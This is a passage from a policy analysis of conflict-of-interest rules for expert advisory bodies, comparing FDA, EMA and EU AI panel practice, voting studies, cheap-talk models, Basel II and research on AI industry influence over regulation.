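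The order also did not limit the government's power over its advisers. An agency can call fewer meetings, overrule its committees or consult other people. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills counted 38 FDA advisory committee meetings in 2024 and 11 in 2025 up to 6 November. McKenzie (2026), in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, reports an investment bank's count that the FDA went against its committees three times out of seven in 2025, compared with 16% of the time from 2020 to 2024. According to GAO, the FDA also held five "expert panels" in 2025 that it regards as exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

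Officials can also choose members who already agree with them. In June 2026 the FDA was preparing a meeting on whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. According to *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026), the panel would include experts who promote these drugs. Barring every company employee therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced committee.

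Makary resigned in May 2026. Kyle Diamantas, who took over as acting commissioner, resigned effective 4 December, and the health department named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). In between, the agency began a nationwide search for new committee members. It invited applications from scientists and consumer representatives, who vote, and did not mention industry seats (FDA 2026).

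### What members should declare

Members know far more about their own finances than the agency does, so a great deal depends on what the form asks. The form for the EU's Scientific Panel on AI, which the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) includes, is in several ways tougher than the FDA's:

| | FDA committees | EU Scientific Panel |
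|---|---|---|
| Period | Current interests and those under negotiation; the last 12 months for speaking, writing and expert-witness work | The last five years for jobs, advisory roles and research support |
| Investments | Any with a link to the meeting's topic | Current holdings above €10,000, or 5% of the votes, in one company |
| Family | Spouse and dependent children | Spouse, children and parents |
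| Publication | Confidential, except for details of waivers | Public for as long as the member serves |
| Checking | Relies on what members declare | Staff may also check public information |

FDA officials told GAO that they do not look at other sources because they consider them unreliable or not directly relevant. That seems a weak reason not to search for a member's name online, especially because the agency would only need to ask the member about anything it found.

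Indirect ties are the easiest to miss. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied patient and consumer representatives on FDA drug committees. For the 234 meetings with votes between 2013 and 2022, they searched online for the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active in the year of the meeting, then looked up the groups' donors. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the company whose drug was under review funded the group. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers counted a group as having no drug-company donors if they could not find any.

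Representatives often did not mention these ties at the meeting. The authors suggest this is partly because the relevant section of the FDA's form is vaguely titled "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and does not mention membership of organisations. They did not test whether the ties changed anyone's vote.

Applicants can have indirect ties to AI companies. A university group may run its experiments on free computing credits from a developer or depend on early access to an unreleased model. A former employee may still own shares in a company that is about to go public. A testing firm may get most of its income from the companies it tests. The EU form asks about "non-monetary support" to the applicant or the applicant's research organisation. This should cover computing credits and model access, but an applicant in a hurry could overlook that, so the form would be better if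 it named both.

Under the Scientific Panel's independence rule, members cannot be employed by or have a contract with any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model from the day they apply until the end of their term. Read literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, so a regulator that copies the rule should limit it to contracts that bring the member money or other benefits.

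The rule is less strict about past employment, because the call for applicants sets no waiting period after leaving a developer. The panel's 60 members include Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. Former employees are valuable because they know how a developer tests its models and where the results can be misleading. Anyone can use their published declarations to judge whether they should advise on a particular question.

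The body should put the same questions to everyone who addresses it. GAO found that at the 17 meetings of the FDA's opioid committees between 2018 and 2025, speakers from the public made a disclosure statement in 109 of 137 presentations. The FDA encourages these statements but does not require them. Some speakers disclosed that the company whose drug was under review had paid for their travel or asked them to speak.

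### Excluding, waiving and recusing

A declared interest is not necessarily a conflict. Officials have to decide whether it could affect the member's advice on the subject under discussion, or whether a reasonable person might think so. The FDA treats actual conflicts and the appearance of a conflict as separate problems.

A member has a financial conflict when the committee's work could affect their own finances or those of close family. Federal law then bars the member from taking part unless the agency grants a waiver, either because the interest is too small to matter or because the need for the member's expertise outweighs it. A member has an "appearance issue" when they have no such stake but their relationships could make people doubt their impartiality. The agency can authorise the member to take part anyway.

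In January 2025, for example, an FDA committee considered an injection for leg pain caused by a damaged spinal disc. One member owned shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing firms. The FDA granted a waiver because it needed the member's expertise and because the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property. Officials posted the waiver on the agency's website before the meeting and explained it at the start.

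When the FDA waives a member's conflict of interest, the law requires it to publish the type, nature and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. That gives critics time to object. But the agency does not publish its appearance authorisations, which also let members with questionable ties take part. It issued 123 of these between the 2018 and 2024 fiscal years. FDA officials told GAO that ethics regulations generally prohibit publishing them.

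The FDA also has no published method for judging financial conflicts. In 2019 it withdrew its ten-step guidance for updating, and it had not issued a replacement by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. So outsiders can see that the FDA let a cancer specialist with shares take part, but they cannot tell whether it would treat another such specialist the same way. The health department accepted GAO's recommendation to set a date for issuing the guidance.

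The EMA works with a grid. For each person, staff consider what kind of interest it is, how recent it is and what role the person would have. The same interest may bar someone from leading an assessment but not from joining the discussion. The main outcomes are:

- No involvement. Current employees of drug companies cannot take part as members or experts.
- No involvement with a particular product. This can apply to someone who recently advised a company on that product.
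- Discussion without a vote. An investigator in a company's trial of a drug may be able to discuss the drug but has to leave before the final deliberation.
- Expert witness. A person whose interests rule out any other role can still answer the committee's questions.

The Scientific Panel has a simpler system, in which the Commission can reject an applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings, not drafting certain opinions or abstaining from certain votes. The published rules do not explain which interests lead to which restriction, so nobody can yet tell how strictly the Commission applies them. The Commission should publish a grid like the EMA's that matches interests to restrictions.

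A grid of restrictions can have gaps, as the French company D & A Pharma showed in court. It had applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, and the Commission refused on the EMA's advice. One expert the EMA consulted was a principal investigator for a rival product. The EMA's policy restricted the part investigators could play in assessing a product they had investigated, but did not bar them from an expert group on a competing product.

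In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It applied a test of objective impartiality, under which the company did not have to prove that the expert was biased, only that the procedure left room for legitimate doubt. The EMA's board adopted a revised conflict-of-interest policy that December.

The judgment matters for AI because the Commission must follow the same general principle of impartiality when it applies the AI Act. If it restricts company A's model after taking advice from an expert who is helping company B test a competing model, A could ask the court to annul the decision, even if the advice was correct. Officials therefore have to check whether experts have ties to the company under review or to its competitors.

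### What the voting studies found

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) was the first large study of FDA votes. Lurie and colleagues, who worked with the consumer group Public Citizen, read the transcripts of 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but members recused themselves because of a conflict in only 1% of cases.

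A study of votes used one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about a particular drug. Excluding the votes of everyone with a conflict made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, and left it unchanged at four. The winning side did not change at any meeting.

They then compared members with and without conflicts who had attended the same meeting. Members with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely to vote for the drug. Surprisingly, those with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for it. Members with ties to the drug's own maker appeared less likely to vote for it, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and was too imprecise to support a conclusion. The researchers suggest that any industry tie may reflect a generally friendly attitude to industry.

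Conflicts can still change a result. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which the study did not cover, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Kanter, publishing as Genevieve Pham-Kanter, later analysed a much larger sample in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014). It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, which was large enough for her to separate members who had ties only to the sponsor (the company applying for approval) from those who also had ties to its competitors.

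She reports odds ratios, which are easier to read as percentages. Suppose a member with no ties has a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor. Her results then imply the following chances for members with ties:

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
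| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

FDA advisory committee members who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were, if anything, less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press release from the Milbank Memorial Fund, which published the study in its journal.

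The study cannot show that financial ties change how members vote, because a company may invite people onto its advisory board who already like its drug. This hardly matters when choosing members, since the tie predicts the vote in either case. A more serious complication is that people with industry ties may know more. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on the same committees, therefore tries to estimate each member's skill separately from bias. A small bias also seldom decides a lopsided vote. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, summarised another paper, which argued that conflicts have little practical effect on outcomes.

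The clearest lesson for AI is that an expert who sits on developer A's advisory board and has no other industry ties should not vote on A's model, however small the fee. The drug studies give less reason to worry about an expert who consults for developers A, B and C and votes on a model from one of them.

That reassurance does not extend to rules for the whole industry. The votes in both studies were mostly about single products, where a sponsor's gain might be a competitor's loss. The draft rule on sixty days of testing would burden A, B and C alike, so an expert with ties to all three has a reason to prefer ten days from each tie. Nobody has done a comparable study of votes on general rules. Until someone does, a regulator should treat ties to several developers as a serious conflict when writing rules.

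Neither study found that experts with ties to a competitor vote against a product, which was the suspicion behind the Hopveus case. The studies and the court can both be right, because the studies measured average behaviour across many meetings, while a court has to decide whether one company had a fair hearing.

### Terms and cooling-off periods

Limited terms let a regulator replace members who have grown too close to the industry or to the officials. FDA members serve up to four years, and their terms overlap, so some members always remember earlier decisions (FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Advisory Committee Membership*). The Scientific Panel's two-year terms, which the Commission can renew, suit a field that changes quickly. But a member who hopes for renewal has a reason not to annoy the officials who decide on it. A single term of three or four years removes that incentive.

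The Commission can dismiss a panel member who no longer meets the independence rules and take a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants. This makes the rules easier to enforce, because removing a member with a conflict need not leave a seat empty.

A cooling-off period is the time that has to pass before an old interest stops counting. The EMA uses three years for most interests, with restrictions that ease over time. But people who had an executive role at a company can never assess its products, and people who led the development of a drug can never assess that drug. The EMA also restricts experts who are about to take a job in the industry.

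If former developers must wait three years to join, their technical knowledge may be out of date by then. Most people who have built frontier models worked at a handful of companies, so a total ban on recent employees would exclude much of the available experience. A narrower rule would bar them from questions about their former employer's models for three years, and from voting on rules that affect the company while they own its shares. They could work on everything else immediately.

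Future jobs deserve as much scrutiny as past ones, because a member who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to please it now. Members should report job talks with a developer as soon as the talks begin, and stop working on matters involving that company the same day. Members of the Scientific Panel must promptly report changes in their interests, including upcoming activities, but the call for applications does not specify when a conversation about a job becomes an interest.

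### The American rule on balance

Conflict rules apply to one member at a time, so a committee can lean heavily to one side even if every member passes the checks. The Federal Advisory Committee Act tries to prevent this by requiring the membership of an American advisory committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and of the committee's functions. It also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence from special interests or from the official who appoints the members.

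The Act does not define balance, and courts have been reluctant to do so. In 1989 consumer advocates argued before a federal appeals court in Washington that a committee on food safety standards did not properly represent consumers. They lost because one judge thought the committee was balanced enough and another held that the law gave judges no standard to apply. The third judge would have found a violation. In 2008 a different appeals court refused to consider whether industry committees on trade policy needed a public health representative, because it too saw no standard to apply.

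Lawsuits over unbalanced membership can succeed in extreme cases. In 2020 a federal judge ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. But an agency that appoints five developers, eight people who usually agree with them and two critics would probably survive such a lawsuit. Lawsuits about secret meetings are easier to win, because a judge can tell whether a meeting was open. A regulator that wants balance will have to set its own numbers for each group, as some standards committees do.

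### Counting the EU Forum's members

The AI Act has a similar rule for its Advisory Forum, but it sets no numbers. ECNL argues that the resulting membership is unbalanced. Of the 174 members the Commission selected, 36 represent organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL concludes that only a fifth of the seats went to groups working for rights and the public interest, and it fears that the Forum could become another place for AI companies to lobby.

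The figure is a rough measure of ECNL's concern, because legal form does not reveal whose interests an organisation serves. A trade association can be a non-profit, and a university may not be registered as one. Academics would normally count towards the non-commercial side of the balance that the Act requires, so the other 138 members include an unknown number of people without commercial interests. Conversely, as the drug committees show, some of the 36 non-profits may take money from AI companies.

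A fair test would classify all 174 members by who funds them. The Commission is best placed to do this, and could publish each organisation's main sources of income next to its name. Vote counts also matter less in a body that mainly splits into discussion groups. In July, before the Forum had rules of procedure, ECNL rightly wrote that those rules and the makeup of the working groups would matter a lot.

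### Counting the council's seats

The fifteen-seat council could look balanced without being so. The five frontier developers hold 33% of the seats. Suppose three of the other ten members depend on developers. One runs a university laboratory on computing credits from B, another heads a charity that gets half its budget from C, and the third leads a start-up association whose largest sponsor is D. Members with an interest in the industry's success would then hold eight of the fifteen seats, or 53%, but readers of the membership list could not see this majority.

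A recusal can leave the conflict of interest in place or create a new one. Suppose the council has to advise on whether A's new model is safe to release, and A's delegate withdraws. The delegates of B, C, D and E remain, and their companies might all gain from a delayed launch. They might also favor leniency, because a harsh standard for A may soon apply to their own models. Either motive is bad for the advice, and officials cannot easily tell which one is influencing it. The three dependent members also remain, so half of the members still taking part have a tie to a developer.

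| Who withdraws from the decision on A's model | Members left | Of whom tied to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| The delegate from A | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| All five developers' delegates | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| All five and the three dependent members | 7 | 0 |

The last option is the best for a decision about one company's model. But if the council's rules require a majority of members to be present, seven is one too few. The council would then need substitutes, and it could do what the FDA does and appoint temporary members with the right expertise for a single meeting. It could keep a reserve list of such people, as the Scientific Panel does.

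Developers can still contribute under the EMA's expert-witness arrangement. Officials could send B, C, D and E written questions about testing methods without showing them A's results. The seven remaining members would read the answers and decide by themselves.

Recusal doesn't work for general rules like the sixty-day test, because all five developers would have to leave every time. Taking away the developers' votes works better. That would leave ten voting members, and the three who depend on developer funding would hold 30% of the votes. The regulator could reduce that share further by replacing one or two of them at the end of their terms, or by asking them to find other funding if they want to stay.

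### Does strict exclusion leave too few experts?

Officials often object that strict conflict rules leave committees short of expertise, because the people who know most about a subject are the ones companies pay. FDA leaders have blamed the rules for their trouble in recruiting, and some evidence supports them. A 2007 law capped the number of conflict waivers, and Congress lifted the cap in 2012. *Conflict of Interest Reform*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that vacancies on FDA committees were as high as 24% in the 2012 fiscal year. A year later they were down to 14%, then a record low (Pink Sheet, *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve*).

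But vacancies later rose above their old level even without a cap, reaching 28% at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*, a report to Congress. The agency contacted people 762 times for that year's 32 meetings. Conflicts of interest kept someone out in 49 of those cases (6.4%), although the report's summary gives 5%. Other reasons kept people away 264 times, more than five times as often. The FDA granted only 12 waivers for 449 attendances.

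These counts probably understate the effect of the rules. Some experts never apply because they know they have a conflict, and others may avoid the form by saying they are too busy. The FDA has also had to correct similar figures for every year from 2016 to 2023. Still, the gap between 49 and 264 is so wide that conflicts are unlikely to be the main reason for empty seats.

The agency also had candidates whom it did not appoint. In the 2024 fiscal year it identified 369 nominees as qualified and willing to serve, filled 116 seats and finished the year with 146 empty. Its new committee on digital health, a field with a lot of industry money, received 300 nominations for nine seats, and 47 of the nominees were qualified and willing. Slow appointments explain at least part of the vacancy rate.

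Shortages do occur in narrow specialities. The committee on obstetrics and urology had seven empty seats and received one nomination all year. Conflicts are also more common where research depends heavily on companies. According to GAO, cancer specialists had to stay out of meetings in 8.5% of cases between 2018 and 2024, compared with 4.8% across the 17 drug committees in its comparison. The cancer committee received 24 of the 51 waivers. But Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 committees they studied kept the share of conflicted participants at or below 20%, so some parts of the FDA managed much better than others under the same rules.

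Frontier AI is probably closer to cancer research than to most of medicine, because so much of the relevant experience comes from a few companies. The Commission still found 60 people for its panel who neither worked for an AI provider nor had a contract with one. A panel can therefore be filled under a strict rule, but it is not yet clear that its members understand a particular test as well as a developer's engineers do. If they don't, officials can call an engineer as a witness without giving the engineer a vote.

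If no qualified voter is free of ties, the regulator should grant a waiver for that meeting only and publish the reasons in advance, as the FDA has to. If the question is about one developer's model, the drug studies suggest choosing someone with ties to several developers over someone tied only to that one.

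## Getting advice the regulator can check

An engineer from an AI developer can give evidence to an advisory body without having a vote, but the developer still has a stake in what the engineer says. Officials therefore have to decide how much of the evidence to believe. Economists have worked out, for a simplified case, how much officials can learn from such evidence.

### How much a biased adviser can tell

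Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows a fact that a decision-maker needs but wants a slightly different decision. The adviser can lie without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check the advice. Economists call this "cheap talk".

Suppose the right testing period for the council's draft rule is between 0 and 100 days, with every length equally likely. The model represents this as a strictness between 0 and 1. Developer A knows the right number, but the regulator does not. The regulator wants the rule to be as close to that number as possible, while A wants it laxer by a fixed amount, b. If b is 0.05, A wants five days fewer than the right number. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and what it wants, so one large miss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance. Columbia University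 lecture slides work through the same version of the model.

The regulator cannot simply ask A for the number. If officials believed every answer, A would say 55 days when the truth was 60. If officials expected this and added five days to whatever A said, A would say 50, and they would have to add ten. As this continued, officials would soon be unable to learn anything from A's answers.

Vaguer statements survive. With b = 0.05, A can credibly send three different messages and no more:

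| Right testing period | A's message | What the regulator sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 53 days | "Short" | 27 days |
| 53 to 87 days | "Medium" | 70 days |
| 87 to 100 days | "Long" | 93 days |

At the boundaries, about 0.53 and 0.87 on the model's scale, A does not care which of the two neighboring messages it sends. At the lower boundary, the right period is 53.3 days and A wants 48.3. The "short" message would produce a rule of 26.7 days and the "medium" message one of 70, both 21.7 days from what A wants. If the right period is slightly shorter, A prefers to say "short", and if it is slightly longer, A prefers to say "medium", so A has no reason to lie.

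A plea for short testing covers more than half the scale, so officials learn little from it, while an admission that testing should be long narrows the answer to a 13-day range. Similarly, people believe witnesses most when they speak against their own interest. Vagueness can also hurt A. If the right period is sixty days, A sends the middle message and officials set seventy.

Without advice, the regulator's best guess is 50 days, and the average squared error on the model's scale is 0.083. With A's three messages, the error falls to 0.016. In days, the typical miss (the square root of that average) falls from about 29 to about 13. The benefit shrinks as A's interests move away from the regulator's:

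| A's bias (b) | Credible messages | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 6 days |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 13 days |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 18 days |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 25 days |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 29 days |

With only one credible message, the regulator learns nothing, because A would say the same thing whatever the truth was.

These figures are the best the two sides can do. The model also allows an outcome in which officials ignore A and A, knowing this, has no reason to say anything useful. An industry and a regulator that distrust each other could get stuck in that outcome. Officials also need to know b. For a real company, they would have to estimate it from what the rule would cost the company.

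### Why five developers are not five opinions

Asking B, C, D and E as well may not solve the problem if they all lean the same way. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn. If both experts lean the same way, the decision-maker does no better by hearing both than by hearing only the less biased one. If they lean in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, and letting the first expert reply to the second can bring out the whole truth.

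When one adviser understates how long testing needs to take, a second adviser who also wants less testing has no reason to object. A campaign group that wants more testing than necessary would object, so the first adviser has to choose a claim that the group cannot easily attack.

Averaging the developers' answers does not help either. Suppose each of the five measures the right period with a small error, then subtracts five days before reporting it. Averaging reduces the measurement errors, but the result is still about five days too low, and would be even with a hundred developers.

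The model's experts all know everything, so it leaves out one benefit of asking several companies. In practice, each developer knows mainly its own AI models, so company B can add facts that company A does not have. Rivals also have a reason to contradict each other where their interests differ, so for each claim, officials can ask which member would lose if they believed it. If no member would, officials need to find someone outside the council who would, and show that person the test records.

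### How companies influence what officials know

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the question is fixed and the adviser only answers it. In practice, companies can also influence which questions officials ask and which facts they see.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) published an early study of how this happens in AI, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They showed the interviewees a list they had drawn up of ways industry influences policy and asked which mattered most. The published framework has 15 such mechanisms.

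Interviewees named agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies can present their own safety policies as the obvious model for regulation, suggest measures of harm that leave out most of it, or keep the discussion on engineering details. One interviewee compared the last tactic to arguing with the military about its own statistics, since the military produces the numbers and knows them better. On the council, A might propose, without making any false claim, that members begin by discussing how to stop testing from delaying useful products. Most answers to that question would shorten the testing period.

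The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission, was an early example of this. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, reports that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. The group dropped proposed "red lines" against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision". The guidelines still won praise around the world, so a reader of the finished text would not have noticed what had been left out.

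Selective disclosure is harder to spot because every document can be genuine. In nine interviews for Wei and colleagues' study, interviewees mentioned companies controlling information, for example by withholding details of their training data. Suppose A has run twenty studies of how long testing should last, three of which found serious new flaws after the tenth day, and sends the regulator only the other seventeen.

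Theory gives more grounds for optimism about checkable advice than about cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which an adviser can withhold information but not lie. In the simplest of these models, withholding does not work. A company with excellent results publishes them, so officials assume that a silent company has worse ones. The company with the next-best results then publishes too, and so on, until only those with the worst results have a reason to stay silent. But this depends on officials knowing that the results exist. A company can safely hold back three of its twenty studies if nobody outside it knows that there were twenty.

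A company can also send too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how well-resourced participants can gain an advantage through the volume of technical material they submit. There is little evidence of this in AI. It came up in only one of the interviews, and Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little support for the idea that it happens through public comments alone. They analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related requests from American agencies. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length.

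That result is weaker evidence about advisory councils than it might seem. Public comments are only one channel, and a company may save its technical case for private meetings. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to the comments, which is where someone trying to overwhelm an agency with material would put most of it. However, they found that trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, which suggests that companies make informal arguments while their associations supply the formal ones. If a council includes both a company and its trade association, officials are hearing from the same interest twice.

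Officials can also come to see the subject as the industry does, without anyone hiding anything from them. In seven interviews, people mentioned the status of company experts and executives, whose views may carry extra weight because of who they are. Nobody suggested that AI officials already identify with the industry, as some financial regulators came to do. *The Political Economy of Basle II*, a paper published by the G24 group of developing countries, called the result in banking "a capture of minds". As a test, it suggests standing back from the details and asking whether the rules still address the problems that justified regulation.

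### When banks measured their own risk

The G24 paper refers to rules on bank capital, which is mostly shareholders' money that absorbs losses before a bank fails. Capital costs banks more than borrowing does, so a small cut in the requirement can be worth billions to a large bank. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, set the first international minimum in 1988. Those crude rules required as much capital for a loan to a secure blue-chip company as for a customer's overdraft, so banks moved into the riskier loans in each category.

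In 1998 the Committee began a revision. It promised to keep the overall level of capital at least as high as before, make competition between banks more equal and cover more kinds of risk. The new rules, Basel II, let banks with enough resources use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and those estimates determined how much capital they needed. Smaller banks used a standard method that relied on outside credit ratings.

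Official impact studies showed that the Committee had broken its first two promises. According to *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012), an American study found that minimum capital requirements would drop by an average of 15.5% for banks using the most advanced approach. A 2006 international study put the drop for these banks at up to 26.7%, while banks on the standard method would need 1.7% more capital than before.

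Lall blames capture by large international banks, which he thinks won because they reached the negotiators first. He doubts that the outcome came from the United States using its power to help its own banks, because Basel II also favoured large banks from other countries, and Congress criticised American regulators for putting the country's regional banks at a disadvantage. He also doubts that it came from governments seeking a deal that would satisfy a broad range of interests at home, because the rules favoured large banks over everyone else.

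The lower requirements would have been correct if the large banks' loans really were safer than the old rules assumed. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) tested this in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using detailed records of German loans and the fact that Germany introduced the new approach in stages. The banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so if a bank predicted that 2% of a group of loans would default, the true figure would be between 2.5% and 3%. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, yet they needed less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests the banks knew about the extra risk.

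Large banks then used their lower capital requirements to expand their lending at the expense of smaller banks, according to Behn and colleagues. In a later summary, the three economists argued that simpler, more transparent rules would work better, and noted that the next set of Basel rules still relied on banks' models.

The German study shows what can happen when a rule relies on numbers that the regulated company produces. An AI regulator would run the same risk if it let A's own danger score for a model decide how long testing should last. A could give its models low scores and test for ten days, while F, which cannot afford a scoring system, would have to test for sixty. The study does not show how the banks persuaded the Committee, so it cannot settle whether Basel II was a case of capture.

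### Counting cases of influence in AI

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to catalogue industry influence on AI policy. The researchers built on studies of the tobacco, oil and drug industries to list 27 mechanisms of capture, then looked for them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles while following the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

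Two people read each article independently and marked the mechanisms they saw. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, partly for 44 and not at all for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any case they could not agree on, which left 249 instances. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was evading the law, through open violations or doubtful interpretations. They also found arguments for the industry's position in 49 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

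The initial disagreement means another team might well have reached a different total. The list is also broader than capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because it includes exaggerating what a technology can do and breaking copyright law. A company can break copyright law without influencing its regulator. The 249 instances are therefore best read as reported conduct that could contribute to capture.

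How often a study finds lobbying depends heavily on its method. Interviewees named advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings, in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the articles they had collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. Journalists probably seldom see lobbying, though it may also be rarer than experts think. The interviews have weaknesses too. Interviewees chose from a list of mechanisms and may have picked some they would not have thought of themselves, and none of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

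Neither study can show that industry influence changed a rule. The interviews record what informed people believed in early 2024, when most did not think American AI policy had been captured. The news study has no comparison group of rules that companies did not try to influence, and Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show causal effects. To get better causal evidence, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts of a rule with what each company asked for.

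### The argument for listening anyway

Some people reply that rules get better when companies help to shape them, and there is much truth in this. Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation desirable, especially in AI, because it gives regulators information and technical skill. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The banks were also right that the 1988 rules were crude.

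Crawford and Sobel's model partly supports the reply. Listening to A reduces the regulator's error from about 29 days to about 13. With b at 0.05, the regulator would do better still by letting A set the rule, because A would choose a period exactly five days too short. This is a serious argument for self-regulation, and it explains why letting banks use their own models could look sensible.

The argument depends on A's bias, b, being small. If b is above about 0.29, A's own rule would be worse than the regulator's blind guess. Officials do not know b, and a company that hopes to write its own rules has an incentive to make it look small. The model also measures only how far a rule is from the right one, not whether it is too lax or too strict. If too little testing can lead to a serious cyberattack, while too much only delays a product, a rule that is reliably a little too lax may do more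 harm than one that is sometimes too strict.

An interviewee who had worked in Congress said that a cryptocurrency exchange had hired former senior officials with experience fighting cybercrime, and that they gave Congress useful information along with points that suited the company. A regulator needs some way to separate the two.

### What the regulator can do, and what it costs

The easiest remedy is for officials to write the questions themselves. Asking "Is sixty days reasonable?" invites an opinion. It would be better to ask, "For each model you released in the past two years, on which day of testing did you find each serious flaw?" A company cannot answer that vaguely without officials noticing. Companies should also name the source of any figure and who else could confirm it. Officials may not know enough to ask the right questions, so they should publish a draft list first and invite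 critics, smaller developers and academics to add to it.

Companies also need to know what to leave out. A page limit on arguments, with data in a separate file, would give officials less to read without losing the evidence. Von Knebel describes how Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they receive, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Writing the table takes time, but it forces officials to work out what each commenter is claiming.

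To counter selective disclosure, the regulator should be able to require companies to hand over raw data. Each company should first provide a complete list of the tests it has run, including unfinished ones, because officials can't ask for missing results, such as A's three awkward studies, if they don't know the tests took place. The requirement has to be legally binding, since the company with the most to hide would be the last to volunteer. The regulator would also have to protect valuable secrets and read a great deal of material. Companies that must hand over every result may run fewer tests, so the regulator should specify a minimum set that every developer has to run.

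Officials can then check the data by repeating some of the tests. Suppose A submits forty results and four are false. If officials rerun ten of the tests at random, they have a 70% chance of catching at least one false result. If they rerun twenty, the chance is about 95%. A company that doesn't know which results officials will check takes a risk with every false result it submits. Under the testing agreements that some institutes already have, officials could rerun tests without showing A's results to its rivals.

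The regulator's own testing is expensive because it needs computing power and skilled staff, who can earn far more at private companies. Borrowing staff from industry is cheaper but creates the conflicts of interest that conduct rules are meant to prevent. Von Knebel reports evidence that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to the industry in their last year in office, though other studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tough.

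Having independent information can also weaken the advice a regulator receives. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) gives the decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model some information of her own and finds that the adviser's messages can become less informative. Roughly, a company can exaggerate more safely if it expects the regulator's own data to pull the decision back towards the truth. This is a reason to demand A's data before telling A what the regulator's tests found, but a poor reason to give up testing, because the model covers only claims that nobody can check, and a rerun test can expose a false result.

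The last remedy is to pay for an informed opponent. The Canada Energy Regulator funds non-profit groups and individuals outside the industry to prepare evidence and take part in its hearings. An AI regulator could pay a university team or a civil society group to argue for the longest testing period that the evidence supports. Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that one such adviser can be more useful than four additional developers, provided that the adviser sees the same data as A. The regulator would therefore have to vet the team and bind it to secrecy. The opponent will also have biases, and a group that depends on the regulator's money may hesitate to criticise the regulator.

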